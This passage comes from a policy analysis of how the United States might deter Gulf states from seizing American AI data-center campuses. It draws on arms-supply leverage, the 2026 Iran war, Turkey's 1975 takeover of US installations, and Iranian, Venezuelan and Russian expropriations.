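Because no treaty forbids it, a president could lawfully withdraw forces or withhold arms after a seizure. That freedom makes a host less sure of protection even if it never seizes a campus, which weakens the deterrent. Neither the joint statement nor the Qatari order makes protection depend on how the host treats American property.

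### Weapons that need American parts

The United States could do a host a lot of harm without withdrawing any troops. Roll (2026) argues in *Why the Gulf Monarchies Will Not Turn Away from the United States* that the Gulf states depend on far more than the presence of American troops. The American missile defense systems Patriot and THAAD proved indispensable against Iran. Many of the Gulf states' other forces rely on American technology, spare parts, maintenance and training, and Roll thinks they would need decades to reduce that dependence.

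A host could keep the launchers it had bought, but each interceptor works only once. In a long war the host would run short and need Washington's permission to buy more. Washington can also suspend undelivered orders under the standard terms of US government arms sales when the national interest requires it.

Presidents have used this power selectively. In 2021 Biden paused sales of offensive weapons to Saudi Arabia because of the war in Yemen, but kept supplying defensive ones. The pause lasted until August 2024. After a campus seizure, a president would probably also hold back fighters first and interceptors last, because a shortage of interceptors could kill civilians, including Americans who live in the Gulf.

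Suppose a host values continued American supply of interceptors for its air defenses at $60 billion and future deliveries of fighters at $10 billion. It thinks that if it seized a campus, there would be a 5 percent chance of Washington cutting off the interceptors and a 60 percent chance of it withholding the fighters. The host's expected loss is $3 billion on the interceptors and $6 billion on the fighters. The possible loss of the fighters is the stronger deterrent, even though the host values them far less, because it thinks Washington is much more likely to withhold them.

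The host could buy some weapons elsewhere. In October 2026 the UAE deepened its defense ties with France through a deal on the Rafale F5 fighter (Rahman and Rose, 2026). French fighters would soften the loss of American ones, but they would not replace the THAAD missile defense system. The host could not easily switch to Chinese or Russian weapons either, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes of Saudi Arabia.

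### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 9 September 2025, Israeli aircraft bombed a meeting of Hamas officials in Doha, Qatar. The strike killed six people but missed its targets. Qatar hosts Al Udeid, the largest American base in the region, and has spent more than $8 billion on it since 2003, yet the United States gave Qatar no advance warning.

Qatar responded by suspending its mediation between Israel and Hamas. Within three weeks it had an apology from the Israeli prime minister and Trump's executive order. Saudi Arabia had meanwhile signed a mutual defense agreement with Pakistan. American protection had not stopped another American partner from attacking Qatar, but Qatar had found that it could get a better promise by withholding something Washington needed.

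A harder test came five months later, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and Iran struck back at the Gulf states as well. Four weeks into the war, Cook wrote in *The Gulf Didn't Want the Iran War* that the UAE was bearing the brunt of the assault. Gulf air defenses worked fairly well at first. Marks reports in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that the UAE intercepted ballistic missiles and that Qatar stopped several attacks. But enough attacks got through to seriously damage energy plants.

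The United States was already fighting Iran when the missiles arrived, so the war doesn't show whether Trump would have gone to war for Qatar.

American data centers were among the first targets. Amazon said on 2 March that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power to the buildings, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported that Iran hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain again the day after its Revolutionary Guards threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple.

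The two sides stopped shooting in April and signed a memorandum on 17 June that gave them 60 days to negotiate. The truce collapsed in July after Iran allegedly attacked three ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Later that month, the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the core of Amazon's site in Bahrain. *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (w.media, 2026) found no confirmation on Amazon's status page, though Just Security treats the strike as fact.

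### How Gulf governments judged the protection

Most Gulf governments trusted Washington less after the first months of war. Sanam Vakil of Chatham House, a London think tank, said the American guarantee was "no longer reliable in the way they thought it was", in News Times' *Gulf countries confront questions about relying on US for protection* (2026). Reuters reached a similar conclusion in June after interviewing Gulf sources, diplomats and analysts, in the Star-Telegram's *Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war*. A senior Gulf official told the agency that the situation was unequivocally worse than before the war. Gulf governments had also increased their contacts with Tehran, hoping to reduce the risk of another confrontation.

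Jonathan Fulton, who teaches at Zayed University in the UAE, argues in the NUS Middle East Institute's *The Gulf Is Not What It Was* that Abu Dhabi, by contrast, has committed itself further to its ties with Washington and Israel. The Emiratis blamed Iran for attacking them after they had spent about seven years trying to improve relations with it. Fulton says the other five Gulf monarchies continue in "wary reliance" on the United States. They have kept their American bases and still buy American arms, but they privately doubt the Trump administration's judgment.

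The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, called the alliance with the United States "stronger and more determined than ever" (Combs, 2026, *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*). Ambassadors are expected to say such things, but the UAE's actions also suggest a close relationship. In August the two countries announced a joint military AI task force in Abu Dhabi (Ata, 2026, *Abu Dhabi to host new UAE-US military AI unit*). It will have only about 20 specialists, so it is better evidence of goodwill than of added protection.

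### Is protection worth more after a war?

The war could have strengthened or weakened deterrence. A host that has just come under attack needs American protection more, so it should be more afraid of losing it. But it has also seen how much damage gets through despite that protection, and may decide that it has little to lose.

Both effects can be real, and the larger one determines the net result. Suppose a major Iranian attack would cost a host $200 billion without American help. Before the war, the host put the chance of such an attack at 2 percent a year and thought American help would prevent half the damage. The help was therefore worth 0.02 × 200 × 0.5, or $2 billion a year, which has a present value of $20 billion at a discount rate of 10 percent.

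| The host's beliefs | Chance of attack each year | Share of damage prevented | Present value of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 2% | 50% | $20 billion |
| After the war, with the same trust | 10% | 50% | $100 billion |
| After the war, with much less trust | 10% | 20% | $40 billion |
| After the war, if the American presence attracts attacks | 10% with the Americans, 6% without | 20% | Minus $40 billion |

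In the third row, the host has lost most of its confidence in American help but still values that help twice as much as it did before the war. When the danger rises fivefold, protection has to lose more than four-fifths of its effectiveness before it is worth less than it was before the war.

The last row describes the most serious weakness in this part of the deterrent. Iran attacked the Gulf states during a war that the United States and Israel started, and American bases were among its targets. A ruler who concluded that the American presence brought more danger than it prevented would welcome a withdrawal, so the threat of one would not deter him. An understanding with Iran would also weaken the threat of withdrawal, because it would lower the chance of attack.

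Gulf governments don't act as if they believe the last row. Guzansky and Tira (2026), in *The War with Iran from the Perspective of the Gulf States*, expected them to keep hedging because they had no good alternative. Roll also finds no good alternative. China stayed neutral, Russia kept its close ties with Iran, and Turkey and Pakistan gave no meaningful military help. In August 2026 Turkey and Pakistan signed the Mecca Pact with Saudi Arabia, but Roll doubts that it provides reliable protection.

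A sudden withdrawal would also leave the host worse off than if it had never had American troops. It would lose its protector in the middle of a dispute, with an angry neighbor nearby and no time to find a replacement. The UAE, where the largest campus is being built, probably has the most to fear from this, since it was attacked the most and has since moved closest to Washington.

### Why Washington might not punish

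Withdrawing American forces from the UAE would mean giving up Al Dhafra Air Base. Withdrawing them from Qatar would mean giving up Al Udeid, the regional headquarters for American forces in the Middle East. Iran would benefit most in either case. Few presidents would accept that over one campus, and the host knows it. The host could even deter the other penalties by threatening to expel American forces if Washington froze its money or cut off its chip supply.

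But Washington has punished the host of an important base without losing access to it. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 program for buying Russian air defenses, and American aircraft kept using Incirlik Air Base in southern Turkey. The bases are therefore a stronger reason to doubt a full withdrawal than to doubt a smaller penalty.

American officials also worry about pushing Gulf states towards China. The war made a military turn to China less believable. Fulton describes China as supplying industrial goods that helped keep Iranian factories running while relying on the Gulf states to protect hundreds of thousands of its citizens. Gulf leaders noticed that France, South Korea and Ukraine, among others, helped them. The Carnegie Endowment adds that Saudi leaders will lose credibility if they keep threatening to diversify towards China without doing it. But a host that had seized a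 campus could offer Beijing something more tempting, and Washington might respond less harshly for fear that Chinese companies would end up using the chips.

The companies might lobby against punishing the host. Roll notes that partnerships with Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and BlackRock give influential American firms a stake in good relations with the Gulf. Seizing only one tenant's cluster would divide the companies, since those that still had working data centers in the country would want the dispute to end quickly.

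Trump's family also has business ties to the Emirati leadership. Just Security reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. The purchase came before the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 in November 2025, but the timing does not prove that it influenced the approval. Roll estimates that Trump's businesses received around $300 million from Gulf entities in 2025. The White House has denied that the family's businesses create conflicts of interest.

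The host's beliefs about the president's motives matter more here than his actual motives. An Emirati official might expect Trump to hesitate before freezing the property of his family's business partner, and that expectation alone lowers q, the chance of punishment as the host sees it. The official could be wrong, because a president already under suspicion could feel pressure to look tough, and the next president would have no such partner to protect.

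### Do economic threats work better on friends?

The close relationship between Washington and the Gulf may make punishment unlikely, but the threat of it could still work. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that economic threats tend to win more concessions from allies than from adversaries.

Adversaries resist sanctions more often than allies do because they expect more quarrels with the country threatening them. An adversary that gives way now will be weaker in the next quarrel and will have a reputation for yielding, so it often prefers to suffer the sanctions. An ally expects few such quarrels, so it can simply compare what it would lose by giving way with what it would lose under the sanctions, and it will often give way.

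But governments are more willing to punish adversaries, whose losses they don't regret. They threaten an ally only when the ally would suffer much more than they would. So they use sanctions most readily where sanctions achieve least, which is the paradox of the title. Drezner tested the argument on a large set of twentieth-century sanctions and on cases such as the American efforts to stop both Koreas from acquiring nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s South Korea, an ally, dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after Washington threatened its loans and its alliance. North Korea was much harder to coerce.

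If Drezner is right, American threats would work better before a seizure than after one. As long as the UAE regards the United States as a long-term partner, a threat to withhold fighters or chips should be fairly effective in a dispute over who runs the machines. But a seizure would make both sides expect more conflict. The host might then refuse to return the campus because, like an adversary facing sanctions, it would expect giving way to invite further demands.

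An ally that intends to give way usually does so before the penalty arrives, so the allies that Washington has to punish are the stubborn ones, such as Turkey.

### Turkey takes over American installations, 1975

Turkey invaded Cyprus on 20 July 1974, five days after a coup there backed by the military government in Greece. It used American weapons, which American law allowed it to use only for limited purposes such as self-defense. Congress responded with an arms embargo, which took effect on 5 February 1975 over President Ford's objections.

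Turkey first waited for Congress to change its mind. On 24 July the House of Representatives voted 223 to 206 against easing the embargo. The next day Turkey declared its 1969 defense agreement with the United States void. It announced that its armed forces would take control of the more than 20 American military installations in the country, except Incirlik, which could continue its work for NATO.

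The takeover was much like a campus seizure in which the host takes control but not ownership. The American staff stayed, but Turkish officers took charge and the intelligence work stopped. The Americans had been monitoring Soviet military activity, including missile tests, from Sinop on the Black Sea and a radar station near Diyarbakır. They lost most of that monitoring for about three years, when they needed it to check Soviet compliance with arms control agreements.

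Turkey lost deliveries of new weapons and, more seriously, of spare parts for its largely American equipment. Some of its aircraft could not fly. It bought what it could from other NATO members and began to build up its own arms industry.

Washington gave way in stages. In October 1975 Congress released some weapons that Turkey had already ordered. In March 1976 the two governments agreed on a new defense arrangement with $1 billion in aid over four years, but Congress did not approve it. President Carter then asked Congress to end the embargo, and on 1 August 1978 the House agreed by 208 votes to 205. The embargo ended that September, and Turkey let the Americans reopen their main intelligence sites in October. A new defense agreement followed in March 1980. Turkish troops have remained in the north of Cyprus ever since the invasion.

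The Turkish case weakens the argument that the threat of losing American protection would deter a host. Washington never withdrew its promise to defend Turkey under the NATO treaty, even with Turkish officers in charge of American listening posts, because it needed Turkey against the Soviet Union. Its lesser penalty was to withhold arms, which it was already doing when Turkey took over the installations. Turkey therefore had little left to lose, and it gained something to trade for the weapons. A Gulf host that had already lost access to American arms over another quarrel, such as a war in Yemen or ties with China, might seize a campus for the same reasons.

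Two differences make the outcome harder to predict for a Gulf campus. Turkey had little use for a listening post and could easily give it back, whereas a Gulf host could profit from AI chips for as long as it kept them. But the Gulf states have no equivalent of the NATO treaty, so Washington could threaten to leave them undefended without breaking its word to other allies. Making that threat to Turkey in 1975 would have meant breaking its word to 13 other NATO members.

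### Does a campus tie the United States to its host's defense?

Some writers expected the campuses to strengthen American protection of their hosts. Kody McKinley, a veteran of US Army special operations, argued in *Silicon Statecraft* (War on the Rocks, 2025) that data centers are "the new military bases", and that well-designed deals would give Washington influence harder to dislodge than a forward base. He warned that this influence would be fragile if the sites were easy to knock out. Just before the war, CSIS predicted that computing would bind Washington to the Gulf as oil had.

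If Washington would defend a campus for the sake of American companies, it would also be defending the country around it. That would give the host another reason to want those companies on its soil and not to drive them out.

The war gave this idea little support. Amazon's data centers drew Iranian fire, with no sign of extra American protection. In July Just Security reported that the company's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March. The Revolutionary Guards had also threatened Stargate UAE in a video. Just Security concluded that the AI deals had not bound the United States to the Gulf's defense, and that Abu Dhabi and Riyadh were instead dealing with the consequences of an American-led war.

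Amazon's sites are an imperfect test because they were ordinary cloud data centers, and a president might care more about a gigawatt of OpenAI's computing. The AI relationship also survived the attacks. In July the Commerce Department eased controls on chip exports to the UAE, partly to reward the country for its support in the war. But the fighting may leave American companies with less to defend. In a model that Just Security describes, a six-month construction delay, higher building costs and war insurance together push the returns on a data center in the UAE below those in the United States.

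Marks argues that the Gulf states should defend AI campuses as they defend oil and water plants, with their own interceptors and anti-drone systems. Much of that equipment would have to come from the United States. A host that seized a campus would need American interceptors to protect it, and the United States would have one less reason to supply them.

Yet the tie also makes withdrawal harder. If the host seized OpenAI's cluster but left Microsoft's data centers running elsewhere in the country, Washington could not withdraw the host's air defense without also exposing Microsoft's machines and employees to missile attack.

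## When has economic interdependence failed to prevent expropriation?

Iran, Venezuela and Russia each took foreign property while they owned billions of dollars of assets in the West. Iran and Venezuela lost the use of those assets after they began taking property, and Russia lost the use of its assets shortly before. The risk of this loss did not stop Iran and Venezuela from taking property, or Russia from starting the war that led to the freezing of its assets. Well-known failures like these can't show how often economic hostages fail to deter, but they can show which step in the argument for deterrence was wrong.

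### Iran, 1979–81

In the 1970s Iran was a rich monarchy allied with the United States, and the United States had the same three kinds of leverage over Iran that it now has over the Gulf states. Iran had about $12 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and in American banks, including their European branches. Its industry used American technology, and its air force flew American F-14 fighters that needed American spare parts. American companies, in turn, owned shares in Iranian banks, insurers and factories.

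The shah of Iran fled in January 1979, and supporters of Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini took power in February. The main expropriations came months before the seizure of the US embassy and the American freeze on Iranian assets.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1979 | Iran nationalizes private banks and insurance companies, many with foreign shareholders |
| 5 July 1979 | It nationalizes heavy industries such as metals and cars, along with factories owned by some 50 people tied to the shah |
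| 4 November 1979 | Students seize the US embassy in Tehran |
| 14 November 1979 | President Carter freezes Iranian government assets |
| January 1980 | Iran annuls oil agreements that it considers contrary to its 1951 nationalization law |
| 19 January 1981 | The Algiers Accords settle the dispute |

In the summer of 1979, Iran's new government had little reason to expect the United States to freeze its money over the takeovers. Most of the owners it targeted were Iranian, its laws promised some compensation, and the Carter administration was trying to build a working relationship with Iran. Washington had not threatened a freeze, and four months passed without one.

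The students who seized the US embassy in Tehran did not control Iran's reserves and had not asked the prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, who resigned two days later. Khomeini endorsed the seizure and gained power from it because it helped his supporters defeat the moderates, while the country as a whole bore the losses.

Carter's freeze was also partly an attempt to keep Iran's deposits, the economic hostage, in American banks. He signed the order hours after Iran's acting foreign minister announced that the country would withdraw them. Later that month the US Treasury secretary flew to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait to assure them that their own deposits were safe.

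The deterrent failed to prevent Iran's takeovers mainly because nobody had threatened Iran's assets beforehand. A Hague tribunal later awarded Americans somewhat more than $2 billion for lost property and unpaid contracts. If Iran valued what it took at $2 billion and had $12 billion at risk, a one-in-six chance of losing the full $12 billion should have been enough to deter a government that cared only about money. Iran's new rulers either thought the chance was lower or did not think about it in those terms.

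The threat to withdraw American protection failed for a different reason. Khomeini's supporters did not fear losing that protection, because they saw the United States as the country most likely to attack them. They remembered that the CIA had helped overthrow an elected prime minister in 1953. They had canceled most of the shah's American arms orders themselves.

### How Iran's frozen money paid claims

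The money proved much more useful for settling the dispute than it had been for preventing it. In September 1980 Khomeini listed the release of Iran's assets among his conditions for freeing the Americans. Iraq invaded ten days later, and Iran then needed cash badly. Algeria negotiated an agreement that worked as follows:

1. The United States moved about $8 billion of Iran's money into an Algerian account at the Bank of England. It came from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and from American banks' overseas branches.
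2. On 20 January 1981 the last 52 hostages left Iran. About $3.7 billion then went to banks to pay off loans to Iran, $1.4 billion stayed in reserve for disputed bank claims, and Iran got about $2.9 billion back.
3. American banks later handed over roughly $2 billion from their domestic branches. Half of it went into a security account in the Netherlands for other American claimants, and the rest went to Iran.
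4. A tribunal in The Hague, with three American, three Iranian and three neutral members, judged the claims. It paid successful claimants from the security account, which Iran had to refill whenever the balance fell below $500 million.

Iran kept the account above that level until 1992. American companies had to give up their lawsuits in US courts, and in return they could be paid from a fund that Iran could not withdraw. This was possible because one president controlled the frozen assets and could trade them all at once, and because they were worth several times as much as the claims.

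The accords set a rather weak precedent for deterrence, though. Iran repaid loans it already owed, and its payments to companies were close to the value of what it had taken, plus interest. A government that expects to pay only the market price has little financial reason not to take the property. The problem is worse for AI chips that export controls stop a host from buying, because seizing them and later paying the market price would amount to a purchase that Washington had refused to allow. A settlement over a campus would need to return control of the machines or impose a penalty well above what they cost.

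### Venezuela takes the oil projects

Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, had owned all of the American refiner Citgo since 1990. Citgo gave PDVSA a large business in the United States and a dependable buyer for its heavy crude oil. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *CITGO Opinion* (2025) describes Citgo as the fifth-largest refiner in the United States, supplying about 4,000 gas stations. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips had spent billions of dollars on heavy-oil projects in Venezuela's Orinoco Belt at the invitation of earlier governments.

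In February 2007 Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, ordered foreign companies in the Orinoco Belt to give the state oil company, PDVSA, at least 60 percent of their projects. PDVSA took over operations on 1 May. Chevron, Total, BP and Statoil accepted smaller shares, but ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused and lost their projects by the end of June.

Chávez had good reasons to expect a slow, mild response. The United States was importing more than a million barrels of Venezuelan oil a day, and oil prices were rising toward a record $147 in July 2008. Courts also usually presume that a state-owned company is separate from its state, which protected Citgo's shares from judgments against Venezuela.

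ExxonMobil tried to punish Venezuela quickly. In January 2008 it persuaded a London judge to freeze up to $12 billion of PDVSA's assets worldwide. Chávez threatened to stop selling oil to the United States, and in March another London judge lifted the order, partly because PDVSA had little connection with England. A smaller freeze of about $300 million in New York survived.

After that the companies had to rely on arbitration, which produced very different results for the two of them.

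| Company | What Venezuela took | Main awards |
|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | Its share of the Cerro Negro oil project, 2007 | $908 million in 2011. A further $1.6 billion in 2014, most of which an annulment committee struck out in 2017 |
| ConocoPhillips | Its shares of the Petrozuata, Hamaca and Corocoro oil projects, 2007 | About $2 billion from PDVSA in 2018, and $8.7 billion from the state in 2019 |
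| Crystallex, a Canadian mining company | The Las Cristinas gold project, 2011 | $1.2 billion plus interest in 2016 |

After ConocoPhillips seized some of PDVSA's property in the Caribbean in 2018, PDVSA paid part of what it owed the company, but it stopped paying the following year.

### The long road to Citgo

Crystallex lost its mine four years after the oil companies lost their projects, but it found a way to reach Citgo. It argued in a Delaware court that PDVSA was the state's "alter ego", so closely connected to the state that its property should be available to pay the state's debts. The court agreed in August 2018, and an appeals court upheld the decision in July 2019.

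Much of the evidence came from how Chávez's government controlled PDVSA. The appeals court noted that Chávez had dismissed roughly 40 percent of the company's workforce in 2002, that its presidents were usually senior cabinet members, and that the state made it supply allies with cheap oil. Abu Dhabi's state funds are run much more professionally. But if the government used one of them to carry out a campus seizure, an American creditor would have a better argument that the fund and the state were the same entity.

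The court then prepared to sell PDV Holding, the Delaware company that owns Citgo through another holding company. Energy Connects' *Elliott Affiliate's $6 Billion Citgo-Shares Bid Wins Auction* calls the dispute a battle over Venezuela's largest foreign asset. Other creditors filed at least 30 more actions in the same court after Crystallex filed its own. In November 2025, Judge Leonard Stark approved a bid of about $5.9 billion from Amber Energy, an affiliate of the investment firm Elliott, after four years of arguments about how to run the auction, who could take part and whether its organizers were biased. Stark put the fair value of the shares at less than $10 billion. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Order (I) Approving Stock Purchase Agreement* authorized the sale free of existing claims on the shares.

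Creditors get paid in the order they filed successful motions to attach the shares. Crystallex is first. ConocoPhillips is third with a $1.4 billion judgment, but its largest claim, an estimated $11.5 billion with interest, is fourteenth. At a price of $5.9 billion, the money would run out before reaching that claim, and ConocoPhillips would recover about $1.5 billion of the roughly $12.9 billion it is owed, or 11 percent.

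American troops captured Nicolás Maduro, Chávez's successor, in January 2026, but the forced sale of Citgo went ahead (Blum 2026, *Paul Singer’s Elliott positioned to win Venezuela’s forced sale of Citgo Petroleum*). Venezuela had appealed, and it joined PDVSA and Citgo in asking the appeals court to halt the sale (Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela, *Opposed Motion for a Stay Pending Appeal*). Crystallex then questioned whether the country's lawyers still had authority to act under Delcy Rodríguez's new administration (Law360, *Crystallex Warns Of Delay Tactic In Citgo Sale Appeal*). At the main hearing, judges seemed skeptical that an appearance of bias was enough to overturn the sale (Law360, *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*).

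The latest challenge comes from Gold Reserve, a mining company next in line after the creditors that $5.9 billion would cover. La República's *Gold Reserve solicita a tribunal estadounidense reabrir subasta de Citgo* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company asked the Delaware court to reopen the auction because strong refining margins had made Citgo much more valuable. *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* (Mann, 2026) adds that Gold Reserve cited a bid of $12.13 billion. If all of it went to the creditors in order, about $3.6 billion would go toward ConocoPhillips's largest claim. Nineteen years after losing its projects, ConocoPhillips still does not know whether it will recover most of its money.

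### Did the delay weaken the deterrent?

The delay greatly weakened the deterrent, because a ruler cares much less about a distant loss than an immediate one. Suppose Citgo was worth $10 billion to Venezuela in 2007, and Venezuela could keep its profits until it lost the company. The government in Caracas lost control of Citgo in 2019, when the United States recognized the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as president and imposed sanctions on PDVSA. The table shows how large that loss would have seemed in 2007 to a ruler who knew exactly when it would come.

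| When Venezuela loses Citgo | Ruler discounts at 10 percent a year | Ruler discounts at 20 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| At once | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| After 12 years, as in 2019 | $3.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| After 19 years, if ownership changes in 2026 | $1.6 billion | $0.3 billion |

Even at the lower discount rate, a 12-year wait cuts the present value of the penalty by two-thirds. Chávez could not have been certain that the penalty would come, so he should have counted only part of the remaining third. He died in 2013, while PDVSA still owned and controlled Citgo.

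Interest on the awards did not make up for this. ConocoPhillips's claim against the state grew from $8.7 billion to about $11.5 billion, but the creditors in this case can collect no more than Citgo is worth. Once their claims exceeded that value, more interest mostly changed how they would divide the money.

Delay also gave Venezuela time to take money out of Citgo, the hostage asset. In 2015 Citgo's holding company borrowed about $2.8 billion and sent most of it to PDVSA as dividends. The following year PDVSA pledged 50.1 percent of the holding company's shares to bondholders, and then defaulted. *U.S. court of appeals confirms validity of PDVSA 2020 bonds* (De La Cruz, 2026) reports that a court in New York upheld the bonds on 27 October. A Gulf fund could do the same more discreetly by borrowing against its American shares and bringing the money home, leaving the lenders to face the consequences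 of a freeze.

The US government has caused some of the more recent delay. Nobody can complete the Citgo sale without permission from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and Stark thought that uncertainty about this may have discouraged some bidders and lowered some offers. Since October 2019, OFAC has repeatedly postponed an authorization that would let the bondholders pursue their shares. *General License No. 5AA* (2026), issued on 4 November, postponed it again, to 18 December. Until then, the bondholders need specific permission for any sale or transfer of the shares, according to OFAC's guidance on an earlier version of the license.

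A president who wants to hold frozen assets hostage as leverage over a foreign government will not want private creditors to sell them, but the creditors want a sale as soon as possible, even if it leaves the president with nothing to bargain with. The United States has also been reopening business with Venezuela. OFAC's *General License No. 52C* lets established American companies deal with PDVSA under certain conditions, but it does not let creditors enforce judgments against PDVSA's blocked property. A government considering expropriation could reasonably conclude that American companies will return before it has paid those whose assets it seized.

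The law that lets a US president freeze Emirati assets within a day would also have let George W. Bush act against Citgo in 2007. He left the dispute to the oil companies. The 12-year delay therefore resulted from presidential choice as much as from the court process. If G42 owned the chips in a seized cluster, the UAE might expect another president to leave the dispute to OpenAI's lawyers.

### Russia and the reserves it thought were safe

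Russia held about $640 billion of gold and foreign currency when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. It had spent several years preparing for American sanctions. In spring 2018 it sold most of its US government debt, and by mid-2021 it had cut the dollar's share of its reserves to about 16 percent. It bought gold and Chinese yuan, but kept around a third of its reserves in euros.

Within four days of the invasion of Ukraine, the European Union, the United States and their partners had blocked about $300 billion of Russia's reserves. Russia had moved its money away from the United States, the government it feared most, but had left it with US allies. Only about $5 billion of the blocked reserves was in the United States. Most was in Europe, at Euroclear, a Belgian depository that holds securities for banks and governments.

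The Kremlin apparently did not expect the West to freeze the Russian central bank's reserves. In March 2022 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that nobody predicting Western sanctions had imagined it. He had an interest in making the freeze look outrageous, but the claim is believable. The West had not frozen the reserves when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and when President Biden threatened severe consequences in early 2022, he did not publicly mention the reserves.

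The deterrent failed first because Russia, the host, in effect misjudged the response. A clear warning might have helped, but it would also have given Russia time to move the money, and Vladimir Putin may have wanted Ukraine enough to accept the loss. He seems to have expected a short war, after which any sanctions would have been easier to negotiate away.

A campus seizure might not provoke as wide a freeze as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did. European governments joined that freeze because Russia had started a large war on their continent, and they might not freeze Emirati deposits over American chips. A Gulf government that moved its money to Europe before seizing a campus could therefore be less exposed to a freeze than Russia was, provided the assets were not dollar securities held through a New York custodian.

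### What Russia took after the freeze

Russian airlines were flying more than 400 planes, worth about $10 billion, that belonged to foreign leasing companies. The EU ordered its companies to end these leases by 28 March 2022. On 14 March, about two weeks after the West froze Russia's reserves, Putin signed a law allowing airlines to register the planes in Russia and keep flying them. The leasing companies recovered only a small number of the planes.

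Russia moved against other foreign businesses more slowly, and often without taking legal title:

- In October 2022 Putin transferred the Sakhalin-1 oil project, which ExxonMobil had run, to a new Russian company. ExxonMobil left with nothing for its 30 percent share.
- In April 2023 he put the Russian power plants of Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper under "temporary management", under a decree that presented such steps as retaliation for foreign measures against Russian property.
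- In July 2023 he did the same to the Russian businesses of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg.
- By late 2024 companies that wanted to sell up and leave needed official permission, had to accept a discount of at least 60 percent, and faced a payment to the state of 35 percent of the business's market value. On a business worth $100 million, those rules could leave the seller with as little as $5 million.

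Under temporary management, the foreign company still owned its shares on paper, but people chosen by the state ran the business. The most likely kind of campus seizure would closely resemble this arrangement.

The threat of sanctions could not deter these seizures because the sanctions were already in place. Before invading Ukraine, Russia might have hesitated to seize 400 planes for fear of losing its $300 billion in the West. Two weeks after the freeze, it had already lost the use of that money, and returning the planes would not have restored it. Turkey was in a similar position in 1975, when it took over American installations after Congress had stopped arms shipments to it.

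The seizure of the planes does not prove this on its own, because the sanctions also made the planes more valuable to Russia. Without the planes, much of its domestic air travel would have stopped. In the seizure condition, the sanctions raised the gain from seizing the planes and lowered the additional penalty. An American chip cutoff could have both effects on a Gulf host.

The freeze on Russian money may still have had some deterrent effect, because Western governments could still confiscate the money. That threat could be one reason Russia did not take every foreign business. But Russia also needed some of the foreign companies to keep operating, and it collected large payments from those that left, so the evidence that the threat restrained it is weak.

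Russian airlines kept most of the foreign-owned planes in service, using parts bought through intermediaries or taken from other aircraft. Russian insurers later paid the owners for some of the planes in settlements that let the airlines keep them. In June 2025 a London court ruled that the owners' own insurers had to pay for many of the others. Insurance reduced the owners' losses but moved part of the cost from Russia to Western insurers. Insured owners of an AI campus would similarly have less reason to press Washington for a harsh response.

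### Who owns the frozen reserves now?

Russia's central bank still owns the reserves but can't use them. Until late 2025 the EU had to renew the freeze every six months by unanimous vote, so a single government friendly to Russia could in principle have released the money. In December 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that keeps the central bank's assets frozen indefinitely.

European governments have treated the income from Russia's frozen reserves differently from the reserves. Many of the frozen bonds have matured, leaving Euroclear with cash that it invests at a profit. In *Belgium’s ‘Golden Goose’ Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine*, Firestone (2026) argues that the cash created by sanctions, unlike the reserves, does not belong to Russia, and that the only legal way to take the reserves is a transfer that pays down the reparations Russia owes Ukraine. The EU has used profits on the assets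 for Ukraine since 2024, but its leaders failed to agree in December 2025 on lending Ukraine the frozen money, mainly because Belgium feared having to repay Russia. The debate returned in September 2026 with the idea of moving the assets to an EU custodian to satisfy Belgium, according to Euronews' *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* (2026).

Russia has responded in court. The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026) reports that a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion in damages, and that Euroclear sued in Belgium to block the ruling. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026) reports that in September the central bank challenged the EU regulation that prevents it from recovering €200 billion from Euroclear. The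 Moscow judgment is of little use in Europe, but Russian courts can reach the assets that Euroclear's clients have stuck in Russia, which makes those assets a counter-hostage to the freeze.

In November 2026, Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said the push to use frozen Russian assets was making international investors doubt the EU's ability to uphold the rule of law, according to Sputnik's *Investors Doubt EU's Commitment to Rule of Law Over Frozen Russian Assets* (2026). Sputnik has an obvious reason to publicize the remark, and Euroclear would face the lawsuits if the EU took the money. Even so, a Gulf government might reasonably expect New York bankers to make the same complaint to an American president.

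The indefinite freeze on Russia's assets shows other governments that a freeze may last for many years, which makes the threat of one more frightening, but it gives Russia less reason to behave better in the hope of getting its money back. Washington would face the same tradeoff after a campus seizure. Releasing the host's frozen assets early in return for the chips would help recover them, but the next host would see that the penalty was short.

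### Comparing the failures

| | Iran | Venezuela | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property taken | Shares in banks, insurers, factories and oil ventures | Oil and gold projects | Leased planes, power plants, consumer businesses and an oil project |
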